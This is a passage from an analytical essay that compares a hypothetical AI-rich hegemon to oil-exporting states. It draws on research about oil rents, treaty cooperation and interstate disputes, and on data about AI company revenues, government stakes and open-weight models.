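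Venezuela also shows that a seller can lose its advantage. It changed its oil law in January 2026 and reopened its fields to foreign companies, but by September Exxon was only reported to be in talks (Lopez 2026, *Venezuela Reopened Its Oil Fields, and Exxon Has Still Not Said Yes*). Sanctions were still in place, so memories of expropriation may not be the main obstacle. A divided US appeals court affirmed that Venezuela must pay more than $100 million to an oil-field investor who had won an arbitration case (Law360, *Split DC Circ. Backs Venezuela's $108M Arbitration Order*). In late August the White House announced an agreement that would give the United States control of around 20 percent of Venezuela's oil reserves (International Bar Association, *Venezuela*). Oil did not protect Venezuela from a much stronger state or that state's courts, but a hegemon would have little to fear from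 either.

### Customers who cannot wait

Oil exporters also get access to foreign markets without making commitments. A country that sells shoes or cars has to persuade other governments to lower their tariffs, and it usually has to lower its own in return. Oil importers don't want to make their fuel more expensive, and according to the World Trade Organization (WTO), petroleum enters countries duty-free more often than any other group of products. An importing country therefore has nothing to offer an oil exporter in a trade negotiation, because it has already given away the concession it would normally trade.

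The Dutch disease also has a political effect, because a strong currency makes imports cheap and local manufacturers then demand protection. When Latin American governments began negotiating a free trade area in the late 1950s, Venezuela insisted on shielding its high-cost factories, and it ratified a much weakened treaty only in 1966. It objected to an Andean common market on similar grounds, and its neighbors went ahead without it in 1969. Venezuela joined in 1973, after they had promised its industry special protection and when it wrongly believed that its oil would soon run out. As a member, it kept protecting its farms and factories, with average tariffs 40 to 50 percent higher than those of Latin America as a whole.

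If this explanation is right, oil producers should face low trade barriers abroad and keep high ones at home. Ross and Voeten found data on both for 77 countries in 2008. Of the 32 oil producers, 22 restricted imports more than their own exports were restricted abroad. Of the other 45 countries, 33 restricted imports less than their own exports were restricted.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from treaties. The comparison does not adjust for income or for what else a country sells. It also counts any country whose production is worth at least $100 per person as an oil producer, including the United States, Israel and New Zealand. Ross and Voeten call their evidence on both explanations only suggestive.

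The idea behind the market-access argument goes back to the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who in 1977 distinguished countries that merely trade from countries that depend on each other. A country depends on its oil supplier, for example, because losing it can stop the country's transport, whereas losing a perfume supplier is only a nuisance. If ending trade would hurt both sides but one more than the other, their interdependence is asymmetrical, and the side that would suffer less has the stronger bargaining position.

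On this view, oil buyers have more reason to cooperate than oil sellers. In a discussion led by the political scientist Hendrix, Ross said that countries more dependent on oil imports do tend to be more cooperative. If the same held for AI, the countries that bought it might accept more international rules, while the country that sold it accepted fewer.

An oil exporter counts as the less dependent side because it can usually replace any one customer, though not all at once. Good Authority's *How oil wealth can make Russia and other countries less cooperative* applies this to Russia, where petroleum made up 70 percent of exports and half of government revenue in 2012. It argues that if Europe stopped buying Russian gas, China and others would gladly buy it.

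An oil exporter can find new customers without controlling the market. In the same discussion, the political scientist Jeff Colgan doubted that OPEC had held much market power since the late 1970s. Most oil exporters can therefore behave badly because somebody will always buy their oil, but they cannot dictate terms. An AI-rich hegemon with few competitors might be able to behave badly and also dictate terms. If so, the record of oil exporters would understate its leverage. It is unclear whether buyers of AI would be as captive as buyers of oil.

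### Does dependence give the seller political power?

In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner used bargaining theory to show that the less economically dependent of two states does not automatically gain political influence over the other, because it may already have used its advantage to get a better price.

Suppose trade between an oil exporter and one customer produces a gain worth 10, and the exporter, which has other customers, gets 7 of it. The exporter also wants the customer's vote at the United Nations, which is worth 3 to the exporter but would cause the customer trouble with its allies equal to a loss of 4. No deal over the vote can benefit both, because the exporter would have to give up at least 4 to get something worth 3. If the customer's loss were only 1, the exporter could lower its price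 by 2 in exchange for the vote, and each side would gain 1. Neither result depends on how they divide the original 10.

The argument assumes that each side knows what the other wants and that the exporter has already bargained as hard as it can. Wagner concedes that a sudden interruption of oil supplies may give the seller more power than market figures suggest. The argument is still a good reason to doubt that a hegemon selling essential AI could charge a high price and also get political concessions without giving anything up in return.

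Wagner's argument is a weaker objection to Ross and Voeten, who mainly explain why oil exporters make few concessions themselves. It even helps clarify their result. Accepting an international court is a concession by the exporter, and other countries could in principle offer something in return. They usually offer access to their markets, which the oil exporter already has. The exporter's willingness to make concessions therefore depends on whether other states still have something it wants and does not yet get.

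### What happened when oil income fell

If easy money makes a government uncooperative, losing the money should make it more cooperative. Mexico is the clearest example in Ross and Voeten. Free trade was long almost unmentionable in Mexican politics. In the early 1980s oil prices fell, interest rates rose and the government badly needed money. From 1985 to 1999 Mexico joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, its successor the WTO, the North American Free Trade Agreement and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It also signed more than twenty other trade agreements as part of a plan to diversify its exports. Over the same period oil fell from 80 percent of Mexican exports to 10 percent.

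Southeast Asia followed a similar course. Indonesia long had the most closed economy in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Indonesia and Malaysia, another oil exporter, were both unenthusiastic about regional trade schemes, several of which failed. After oil prices fell in the late 1980s and early 1990s, the two governments needed other exports and foreign investors. Both came to support regional integration, and ASEAN's members agreed on a free trade area in 1992.

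In these cases, the price of oil fell before the agreements were made, which fits the theory. But the cases don't isolate the effect of oil, because many countries without oil also opened their economies in those years. Mexico's debts would have pushed it toward reform anyway. The new agreements also helped other Mexican industries sell abroad, which partly caused the fall in oil's share of the country's exports.

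The turn toward cooperation also happened because these governments suddenly needed something other countries could provide. An AI-rich hegemon might become more cooperative too if competitors caught up and the price of AI services collapsed. The Mexican and Southeast Asian cases give no reason to expect this without such a shock.

### Leverage without self-sufficiency

In 2010, 27 states got at least half of their export earnings from petroleum. If Ross and Voeten are right, such states are reluctant to accept binding rules because others will buy their petroleum however they behave. These states trade heavily, so their reluctance cannot come from having no use for other countries. The study therefore supports the seller's-leverage argument but offers little evidence about the self-sufficiency argument, which concerns a country that hardly needs to trade.

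The data contain an indirect hint about self-sufficiency. Among countries with little oil, those that trade more relative to the size of their economies accept more binding commitments, but oil-rich countries show no such pattern. Another model separates fuel exports from all other exports and follows changes from year to year. In that model, fuel exports tend to go with less of the more demanding kinds of cooperation and other exports with more, though several of the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If non-fuel trade gives governments a reason to cooperate, a hegemon that did less of it because AI made the same goods at home would have less reason to cooperate. But no country in the data gave up most of its trade because machines had replaced its suppliers, so this remains a guess.

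The domestic-autonomy argument gets only limited support. Ross and Voeten found a clear effect of oil even after controlling for each country's level of democracy. The effect therefore can't come only from oil keeping dictators in power, even though democracies join more organizations. The remaining cause might still be domestic, because two governments with the same democracy score can differ in how much they need their taxpayers, but bargaining with foreigners explains the treaty results better.

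A hegemon also differs from an oil exporter because it is a very large importer. In *The End of the Long American Century*, a 2025 essay on the site Kritik Bakış, Keohane and Nye apply their old argument to the United States. They contend that a country with a trade deficit has the advantage because it can threaten to cut more imports than its partner can cut in reply. China, Mexico and the ASEAN countries each sell the United States more than twice as much as they buy from it. Canada, Colombia and Mexico gave way on immigration when President Trump threatened them with tariffs.

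Oil exporters are an exception to this rule because they can sell far more than they buy without becoming vulnerable. An AI-rich hegemon could be in the same position if its AI were as hard to replace as oil. But if it also stopped importing because AI and robots made everything at home, it would lose one of its main ways of coercing other countries, the threat of closing its market to them. It would also be less afraid of offending them.

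## Does oil income make states more aggressive?

Research on oil and war suggests that oil income makes little difference to how often most governments start conflicts. It may make revolutionary governments much more aggressive, but researchers dispute whether that finding holds beyond a few countries in the Middle East. If rents made an AI-rich hegemon quicker to use force, that would be far more worrying than if they only led it to avoid treaties and international courts, because invasions do other countries much more harm.

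### Who starts the disputes

*Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan 2010) examines whether oil exporters attack other countries, whereas many people assume that oil causes war because countries fight to seize it. The study covers 170 countries from 1945 to 2001. For at least part of that time, 31 of them were petrostates, defined as countries whose net oil exports brought in at least 10 percent of GDP.

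The study counts militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These range from minor confrontations to full-scale wars. The state that wants to change the status quo by force counts as the aggressor, even if the other side fires first.

Petrostates entered an average of 0.69 disputes a year, over 50 percent more than the 0.44 for other states. They were targeted 30 percent more often than other states, but they started disputes 94 percent more often. Attacks by outsiders who want the oil therefore explain less than half of the difference.

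Colgan then separated revolutionary governments from the rest. He counted a government as revolutionary if its leader had come to power with the help of armed force or mass protest and had then transformed the country in at least three of seven respects, such as property ownership, official ideology and the relationship between state and religion. These criteria concern only domestic policy, so a government could not qualify by attacking its neighbors.

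The table gives the estimated number of disputes that a state with average population, income and number of borders would start in a year. The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Government | Petrostate | Other state |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 0.39 (0.22 to 0.67) | 0.16 (0.13 to 0.21) |
| Not revolutionary | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.13) | 0.11 (0.09 to 0.13) |

A petrostate started about as many disputes as a country without oil, and perhaps slightly fewer, unless it had a revolutionary government, in which case it started more than three times as many. Revolutions also made countries without oil more aggressive, but only by about 50 percent. *Quantitative impact of oil and revolution on conflict* (2013), a chapter of Colgan's book *Petro-Aggression*, reports a similar pattern. In countries without much oil, revolutionary governments were about 50 percent more likely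 than others to start disputes, and in petrostates they were about 250 percent more likely.

A small group of governments therefore accounts for much of the petrostates' reputation for aggression. Revolutionary governments held power in only 125 of the 804 petrostate country-years in the data, but at the rates in the table they would have started about 44 percent of the petrostates' disputes. Oil does not seem to bring such governments to power. Among developing countries, revolutionary leaders ruled in 15.8 percent of petrostate country-years and 15.6 percent of the rest.

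### Cheaper wars and costlier ones

Colgan explains this pattern by arguing that oil income both reduces and increases what a leader risks by going to war. It reduces the risk because a leader who can buy support at home is less likely to lose office over a failed or unpopular campaign. Saddam Hussein stayed in power after an eight-year war with Iran that gained Iraq little, and again after the defeat in Kuwait. Ayatollah Khomeini isolated his opponents at home and continued the war with Iraq for six years after Iraq offered to settle in 1982. As of 2010, Colgan knew of no petrostate leader who had lost power because of an adventurous foreign policy.

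Like the domestic-autonomy argument, this one assumes that citizens favor restraint. Colgan concedes that some do not, but reasons that a lost war usually harms a leader more than an uneventful peace does. Where the public wants war, rents could make a peaceful leader less aggressive by letting that leader ignore the public.

Oil money also buys weapons. Colgan reports that petrostates spend a considerably larger share of GDP on their armed forces than other states do. In *Oil, the State, and War* (2022), Emma Ashford found that states with a high oil income per head spend more in absolute terms but not as a share of GDP, according to Vitalis, Andreasson and colleagues (2024) in *Roundtable Review 16-5*. Colgan and Ashford define oil states differently, but on either account oil pays for a larger military than the country could otherwise afford.

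Oil income can also discourage aggression, because war can interrupt exports and lead foreign governments to freeze the exporter's assets, as the United States froze Iran's during the embassy hostage crisis. If the supply stays unreliable, customers switch to other suppliers and fuels. President Chávez of Venezuela threatened to stop selling oil to the United States but did not, most likely because his government needed the money.

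Oil income may even favor peace under a cautious leader, who has little use for the extra freedom it brings and good reason to protect exports, but an aggressive leader uses that freedom. In Colgan's view, revolutions tend to bring aggressive leaders to power because people who avoid risk seldom lead them. Revolutions also remove institutions that might have restrained the winner. Russia in the 1990s had oil and a revolutionary government but was not markedly more aggressive than the Soviet Union had been. Colgan argues that this was because its revolution spread power out instead of concentrating it.

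The statistics fit this account, but they measure only the combined effect of restraint from trade and recklessness from freedom at home. The case of the hegemon depends on the size of each effect.

### How much rests on one war

In *Pax Petrolica?*, Jang and Smith (2021) made the most serious challenge to the finding about revolutionary governments. They analyzed their own data and two datasets from earlier studies, and concluded that oil is associated more with peace than with aggression. They also argued that the apparent effect of revolutionary petrostates came entirely from the Iran–Iraq War of 1980 to 1988. Smith, writing with Waldner, has made a similar objection to the evidence on oil and democracy.

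According to Colgan's reply, *Oil and War* (2021), Jang and Smith added a variable to the statistical models to mark the eighteen country-years of the war, nine for each side. With that variable included, the effect of being a revolutionary petrostate was no longer statistically significant.

The Iran-Iraq War can strongly affect findings about oil and aggression, partly because of how researchers count disputes. Hägerdal (2021), in *Colonial Legacies and U.S. Military Intervention in Oil-Producing States*, points out that both sides attacked merchant ships during the "Tanker War" phase, which the standard datasets record as an unusually large number of separate disputes. Hägerdal adds that Iran, Iraq and Libya make up 73.6 percent of all country-years in which a revolutionary government ruled a petrostate.

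The original study included some checks for this problem. Its result held when Colgan dropped important countries such as Iraq and Iran one at a time, and when he controlled for the Tanker War. These checks do not fully answer Jang and Smith's objection, because dropping Iraq leaves Iran's side of the war in the data, and the Tanker War was only part of the conflict. But a long war between two revolutionary petrostates is what the theory predicts, so excluding it removes some of the theory's best evidence along with a possible distortion.

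Oil probably helped a few revolutionary governments fight, but it is doubtful that this is a general rule. The other half of Colgan's result is better supported, since Jang and Smith also find no sign that oil makes ordinary governments start more disputes.

Counting disputes also misses some kinds of aggression. Libya under Muammar Qadhafi supported insurgents and terrorists in at least thirty countries, and none of that support appears in the dispute data. Vitalis and colleagues report Ashford's finding that oil-rich states back armed groups abroad about as much as major powers do. In other work, Colgan links between a quarter and a half of interstate wars since 1973 to oil through eight mechanisms, only one of which is petrostate aggression.

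### Protection from powerful customers

Oil exporters may also take risks because powerful customers protect them. De Soysa, Gartzke and Lie (2011) make this argument in *Oil, Blood, and Strategy*, using three linked models.

In the first model, a would-be conqueror threatens an oil exporter, and a powerful importer decides whether to defend it. The importer gains the difference between what the oil is worth to it and what it pays. Suppose this gain is $40 billion, and a conqueror who controlled more of the world's oil could take half of that gain by raising prices. If the exporter has a 25 percent chance of holding out alone and a 90 percent chance with help, then helping is worth $13 billion to the importer (65 percent of $20 billion). The importer will fight if fighting costs less than that, and a conqueror who expects this may not attack.

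In the second model, the importer can also seize the oil. Fighting would interrupt the supply, and ruling a foreign population costs more than leaving the job to a local leader, so the importer usually prefers to buy, even from a leader whose foreign policy it dislikes. The more oil it buys, the less willing it is to invade or overthrow that leader.

In the third model, the exporter considers attacking a country that has no oil. If the importer stays out, the attack pays when

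g > c + z × R

where g is what the exporter expects to gain, c is its cost of fighting, R is its oil revenue and z is the share of that revenue it loses because the fighting disrupts exports. The importer could defend the victim, but it would then lose the exporter's oil altogether. It stays out as long as

b < h + (1 − z) × S

where b is what its intervention would achieve, h is its cost of fighting and S is what it normally gains from buying the oil.

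If an exporter earns 100 from oil, fighting would disrupt a tenth of that, and the attack itself would cost 5, the exporter attacks only for a gain of more than 15. If the importer gains 40 from the oil and would spend 10 on fighting, it stays out unless intervening is worth more than 46. A border clash can easily meet both conditions. A major war is less likely to because it would disrupt more exports and give the importer more reason to intervene. The model therefore predicts more small disputes but not more wars. De Soysa and colleagues call this a moral hazard, economists' term for insurance making people careless.

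They tested the prediction on pairs of states from 1946 to 1999, counting a country as an oil exporter if oil brought in at least a third of its export revenue. The odds of starting a dispute with a non-exporter were about 50 percent higher for exporters than for other states. The difference disappeared in disputes with at least one battle death.

The paper also reports that oil exporters were less likely to be the targets of wars, but this result is shakier because it is statistically significant only in the model that treats pairs of exporters separately. The paper states that two exporters are less likely to fight a war with each other than two countries without oil, but its coefficients add up to a higher risk. Iraq's wars with Iran and Kuwait, all oil exporters, probably explain the higher risk.

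Kim and Woods, in *Gas on the Fire*, object that great powers do not protect all oil exporters equally. In their test, petrostates allied with a great power were more likely to start disputes, although Kim and Woods attach caveats to the result. Their main example is Iran's 1971 occupation of Abu Musa and the Tunbs, islands in the Persian Gulf. The Shah's government was not revolutionary, but it had oil and an alliance with the United States, and it could expect Washington to tolerate the occupation. A petrostate can evidently be aggressive without a revolution if it has little reason to fear the consequences.

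### Why the Gulf monarchies behaved differently

Oil money enriched Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as well as Iran, Iraq and Libya, but the three monarchies have started few disputes and stayed close to the United States. Between 1973 and 2019, the United States intervened militarily against Iraq in 22 separate years, against Iran in 18 and against Libya in 8, but never against the monarchies. Hägerdal asks why only some oil states acquired revolutionary governments, a difference that Colgan's study takes as given.

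Hägerdal proposes foreign domination as the answer. Britain installed a king in Iraq and kept forces there after independence. The United States and Britain installed a monarchy in Libya, and in 1953 their intelligence services organized a coup against Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. Rulers who depended on foreign backing built little support at home, so they were easier to overthrow, and the revolutionaries who replaced them resented the powers that had installed them. The Gulf's ruling families, by contrast, were there before colonial officials arrived. In Kuwait, the Sabah family had made substantial concessions to merchants and tribes before it grew rich from oil.

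Hägerdal estimates that a petrostate was about 47 percentage points more likely to have a revolutionary government in any given year if it had become independent under a ruler of this kind. But the data include only four such countries: Egypt, Iran, Iraq and Libya. The estimate therefore mostly reflects the history of those few countries, and Hägerdal's historical comparison is more convincing than the statistics.

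Oil income may also help a government sustain an aggressive foreign policy. Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser sent troops to Yemen and tried to bring down conservative governments across the region. By the late 1970s it had made peace with Israel and allied itself with the United States, in part because a stagnant economy could not support its ambitions. Hägerdal suggests that Egypt might have persisted longer with large oil reserves like Libya's.

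If this account is right, great powers helped create the hostile petrostates they later fought. A hegemon that dominates weaker countries may suffer for it decades later, though leaders seldom plan that far ahead.

### What carries over to a hegemon

None of the 31 petrostates was a hegemon. The Soviet Union, which would have been the closest case during the oil boom of the 1970s, is missing from Colgan's data because the figures were not consistent enough. The mechanisms are still relevant to a hegemon, but some apply much better than others.

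A hegemon has no patron and little need of one, so the protection that de Soysa and colleagues describe cannot apply to it in that form. But importers would still have a reason to stay out of its conflicts, because countries that relied on its AI could lose access if they defended a victim. They would probably tolerate a good deal of aggression as a result. This applies only if the hegemon sells AI abroad, and it is part of the seller's-leverage argument.

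Trade restrains a country only if war endangers its income. A hegemon that earned its wealth by using AI at home would have almost no export revenue to lose, so R in the first inequality would be close to zero, and an attack would be worthwhile whenever g was greater than c. A hegemon that sold AI abroad would have more to lose, but a war against a distant, weak country might not disrupt its sales much unless other customers stopped buying in protest.

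The peaceful record of most petrostates may therefore not carry over to a self-sufficient hegemon. If petrostates keep the peace because they have to keep exporting, such a hegemon would lack that reason, while its leaders might still have the same freedom at home. How much more aggressive this would make it is unknown, because nobody has measured the two effects separately. A country that made most of what it needed would also have less to gain by attacking others, which lowers g, but it could still have motives such as ideology, prestige or fear of a rival.

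Money for weapons would probably change a hegemon's behavior less than a petrostate's, since a hegemon already has the strongest armed forces. But Kim and Woods note that petrostates have to buy their most advanced weapons from a handful of industrial countries, which can refuse to sell. A hegemon that makes its own weapons does not face that limit.

Freedom from punishment at home depends on who governs. Colgan's results are a reason to worry about leaders who have already broken the institutions around them, but they give no reason to expect an ordinary elected government to start more disputes because it receives rents. Once Colgan accounted for revolutionary governments, a country's democracy score made no clear difference to how many disputes it started. Colgan suggests that oil has this effect, while other minerals apparently do not, because state-owned companies run most of the oil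 industry and leaders can easily control the income. This is little more than a guess, since the test on other minerals included only seven country-years with a revolutionary government. If it is correct, it matters here too that AI income goes to companies first.

Recent American conduct offers a rough check on whether a hegemon becomes more aggressive toward countries it needs less. In de Soysa and colleagues' model, an importer is more willing to attack an oil exporter when it buys less oil. In their data, which end in 1999, the United States had fewer rivalries with oil exporters than with other countries, even though it disagreed with them more often in United Nations votes. The shale boom has since made the United States the world's largest oil producer. According to Colgan's *Is oil behind the U.S. attack on Iran?* (Good Authority, 2026), it attacked seven countries between January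 2025 and early March 2026. Five of the seven were significant oil producers, compared with about a fifth of countries worldwide.

The timing fits the prediction, but other facts do not. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, when it still imported much of its oil, and it had bought hardly any oil from Iran for decades before attacking it in 2026. Colgan instead favors the explanation that oil tends to produce badly governed and quarrelsome states, which then clash with the United States. The episode is weak evidence for the self-sufficiency argument, but it does show that a hegemon can use force often without living on rents. An AI-rich hegemon that attacked other countries might therefore have done so even without AI rents.

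## Would AI income free a government the way oil income does?

In late 2026 the American government gets very little money directly from AI. Most of the profit goes to private companies, above all the chip maker NVIDIA, and the government taxes them much as it taxes other firms. Oil income freed governments from relying on taxpayers when it was large, came from abroad and went straight to the state. How closely AI income could match this depends on whether it is a rent, who collects it, how many people it takes to produce, and whether buyers can get something similar elsewhere.

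### Profits and rents

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months ending in October 2026. The cost of making its products took about a quarter of that, and research and overheads took another 8 percent. This left $77.5 billion, or 67 percent, as operating income. In the earlier oil well example, rent was $60 of a barrel's $70 price, or 86 percent. By this measure, the leading AI chip company already looks much like an oil producer.

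Its profit is not all rent in the strict sense, though. An oil well keeps producing even if the owner earns nothing beyond the cost of pumping. An existing chip design also stays in use for a while, but newer ones soon overtake it, and nobody would pay to develop the next one without expecting a profit. Economists call this kind of income a quasi-rent, because it looks like a surplus in any one year but is a necessary payment in the long run. Kuwait's oil does not become obsolete when somebody else finds a better field, but a country that lived on AI would have to keep reinvesting to stay ahead.

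The companies that build AI models seem to keep less. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts Anthropic's revenue at $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and estimates that by the end of October its revenue was running at $80 billion a year. Anthropic is profitable, but it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). That is about ten years of revenue at the October rate, so much of what customers pay Anthropic will go on to cloud companies, chip makers and power plants. NVIDIA also passes money on to its suppliers, some of the most important of which are in Asia. Its commitments to suppliers recently rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

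A Forethought post about middle powers argues that much of AI's value may never reach the AI industry. To produce anything useful, AI needs what economists call complements, such as factories, manual labor, experienced staff, supplier relationships and trusted brands. Most of these are outside the United States. Makers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the value of their technology, and rival AI companies may push each other's prices down. If all of this is right, a large part of the gains from AI will go to people and firms in other countries.

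Suppose AI saves a German car maker $100 million a year and costs its supplier $10 million to run. If two suppliers offer equally good models, they will bid the price down toward $10 million, and the car maker will keep nearly $90 million. A single supplier can charge close to $100 million, and nearly all of the gain becomes rent that flows from Germany to the supplier's country.

Forethought offers the argument as an optimistic case, but by default it expects the United States to become economically dominant, perhaps producing 99 percent of world GDP. The optimistic case depends on complements such as trusted brands and skilled workforces staying scarce. They are valuable because competitors cannot easily reproduce them, but the United States might use AI and capable robots to reproduce much of what they provide. *The Intelligence Curse* expects AI companies to sell to every industry and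 take over as many as they can. An AI supplier that could make cars itself would have less reason to leave the car maker its $90 million.

NVIDIA's profits so far are good evidence that one part of the AI industry can earn enormous rents, but they don't show who gains most from using the chips. If AI transforms the rest of the economy, the gains from using the chips will be larger than the profits from selling them.

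### Owning the resource or taxing it

In most oil-exporting countries the state owns the oil in the ground, and a state company often sells it. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments kept 98 percent of oil profits by 1974. The United States, by contrast, taxes corporate profits at 21 percent.

In the example of the two rulers, mistreating people began to benefit a ruler once taxes on them fell below half of the budget. The US federal government collects roughly $5 trillion a year. To cover half of that, a state that kept 98 percent of AI profits would need profits of about $2.6 trillion, while a state that taxed them at 21 percent would need about $12 trillion, which is more than a third of US GDP.

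Congress could raise the tax rate, but AI companies could lobby against the law, challenge it in court or shift profits abroad. As in Bates and Lien's model of the tax bargain, they would probably also want influence over policy in return for their taxes. A government that depended on taxes from a handful of AI companies would still be accountable, but to far fewer people than now. Those companies might favor good relations with the countries where their customers live. They might also want Washington to fight foreign taxes and regulations.

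Even if the government took shares, it might not gain much say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company owned by the co-founders that holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. A government with a small stake would receive income but could not outvote that company on those matters.

A government has other ways to get what it wants from a private company. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes how the chip maker Intel came to give the government 9.9 percent of its equity in 2025. According to board papers from an unsealed lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against "thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also record advice that refusing would have consequences. Washington had leverage because Intel was counting on federal grants. Private ownership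 is therefore a weaker barrier than it looks, although Intel needed help at the time and the most profitable AI companies do not.

### What Washington collects now

The US government does take a direct cut of some chip exports. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told members of Congress in December 2026 that President Trump had first asked for 50 percent of the proceeds from the company's H200 chip sales to China. Huang offered 15 percent, and they settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). NVIDIA and its rival AMD had earlier agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling weaker chips there.

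NVIDIA's top lawyer reportedly warned that the payment Trump negotiated for chip sales to China had no legal basis, and the administration then devised a 25 percent tariff (The Intellectualist, 2026, *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*). A government that sells its own oil does not need to find a legal basis for taking a share of a private company's sales.

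The arrangement has probably raised little money. As of May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 NVIDIA and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million the two had asked to sell. But an approval is not necessarily a completed sale, as Huamani and Rugaber (2026) note in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. In its forecast for the following quarter, NVIDIA assumes no revenue from data center computing in China.

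The government also owned stakes in 41 companies by December 1, 2026, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. These range from Intel to small mining firms, and most have little to do with AI models. Trump has talked about adding NVIDIA, but as of early December the White House had not yet raised the idea with the company.

Plans for a public wealth fund are still only proposals. In June Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, while Anthropic stayed out. A month later, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that each leading AI company give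 5 percent of its equity to a US sovereign fund. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expected some large public pension plans to profit from Anthropic long before any such proposal was carried out. No president could spend that money, because it would belong to retired teachers and other public employees.

The table gives rough calculations of what several kinds of claim would bring in. It takes federal revenue as $5 trillion.

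| Claim on AI income | Yield | Share of yearly federal revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 21% tax on NVIDIA's operating income, at its latest quarterly rate | $65 billion a year | 1.3% |
| 25% of a Chinese chip market worth $100 billion a year, which is Huang's estimate | $25 billion a year | 0.5% |
| 25% of the sales of about 580,000 H200 chips approved for China, assuming $30,000 per chip | $4.4 billion, once | 0.09% |
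| Dividends on a 5% stake in NVIDIA, at the current rate | $1.2 billion a year | 0.02% |

The government gets more from AI than these lines show, because it also taxes other AI companies, their employees' salaries and investors' capital gains. Taxing one company in the ordinary way would bring in far more than the widely reported deals. The United States is far from the point that *The Intelligence Curse* proposes watching for, when government revenue comes to resemble that of Norway, where oil supplies about 30 percent of it, or Saudi Arabia, where oil supplies 75 percent.

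Small sums can still distort policy. A government that takes a cut of chip sales has a reason to keep allowing sales to a rival, and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected to the 15 percent deal as a gamble with national security to raise revenue. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may offer the government stakes as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. If the insurance worked, the government would lose money whenever it or a foreign government regulated those companies, so it would have a financial reason to oppose other countries' rules.

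A national fund does not necessarily make a government unaccountable. Norway has a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion and remains one of the world's healthiest democracies. But *The Intelligence Curse* points out that Norway already had a stable democracy and a capable, honest bureaucracy when it found oil.

### How few people it takes

Like the oil industry in the Arab states that Beblawi described, AI companies earn a great deal with few employees. Contrary Research gives Anthropic's headcount as 1,097 in 2025, and Sacra puts its annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of that year. The company was hiring quickly, so the headcount may date from earlier in the year than the revenue figure. Even if the staff had tripled by December, annualized revenue would have been about $2.7 million per employee.

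This leaves out the people who make the chips, build the data centers and generate the power. The remaining employees are also hard to replace, unlike the Gulf's foreign workers. Leading AI researchers can take their skills to a competitor, and technology companies have long offered lavish pay and perks to keep such people. Their bargaining power may not last, though. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and if that succeeds, the companies will need fewer researchers too.

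AI could also replace workers in other industries, which oil does not. Headcounts at AI companies therefore understate how far AI might reduce a government's dependence on its population.

### What buyers can use instead

A seller's price depends on the buyer's next-best option. If the best model is worth v to a buyer, and an alternative is worth w and costs q, the most that the seller can charge is

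p = q + (v − w)

If a model is worth $100 to a firm, but the firm could buy another worth $90 for $10, the seller can charge at most $20. If nothing else can do the job, the seller can charge up to $100.

The most important alternatives are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run themselves. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach each open model's benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

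Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

For most work, then, a buyer can get a model about as good as the best ones of last summer, which should hold prices down. But the same lag in months can mean a bigger difference in ability when progress speeds up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail by about 4.4 months and that the length of the tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If L is the lag and D the doubling time, closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

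r = 2^(L/D)

which here is 1.74. If the doubling time fell to two months and the lag stayed the same, the factor would be 4.6. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also finds that open models are improving faster than closed ones, in which case the gap would shrink. On the other hand, Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. Nobody outside the companies can measure that part of the gap.

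Foreign governments also care about who can cut them off, and the number of sellers matters less here. Competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lowers the price, but Washington can restrict all three at once. Only a non-American model or a downloaded one offers protection. Downloaded models are a little like an oil stockpile that never runs down, although they go out of date and need chips and electricity to run. The supply of new ones is also not guaranteed. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and Moonshot could stop releasing its models at any time.

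Oil buyers can usually replace one country's oil with another's, but they cannot quickly replace oil itself. AI buyers can switch to a slightly worse alternative within weeks, so the seller has leverage only while that alternative does not meet their needs.

### Selling AI abroad or using it at home

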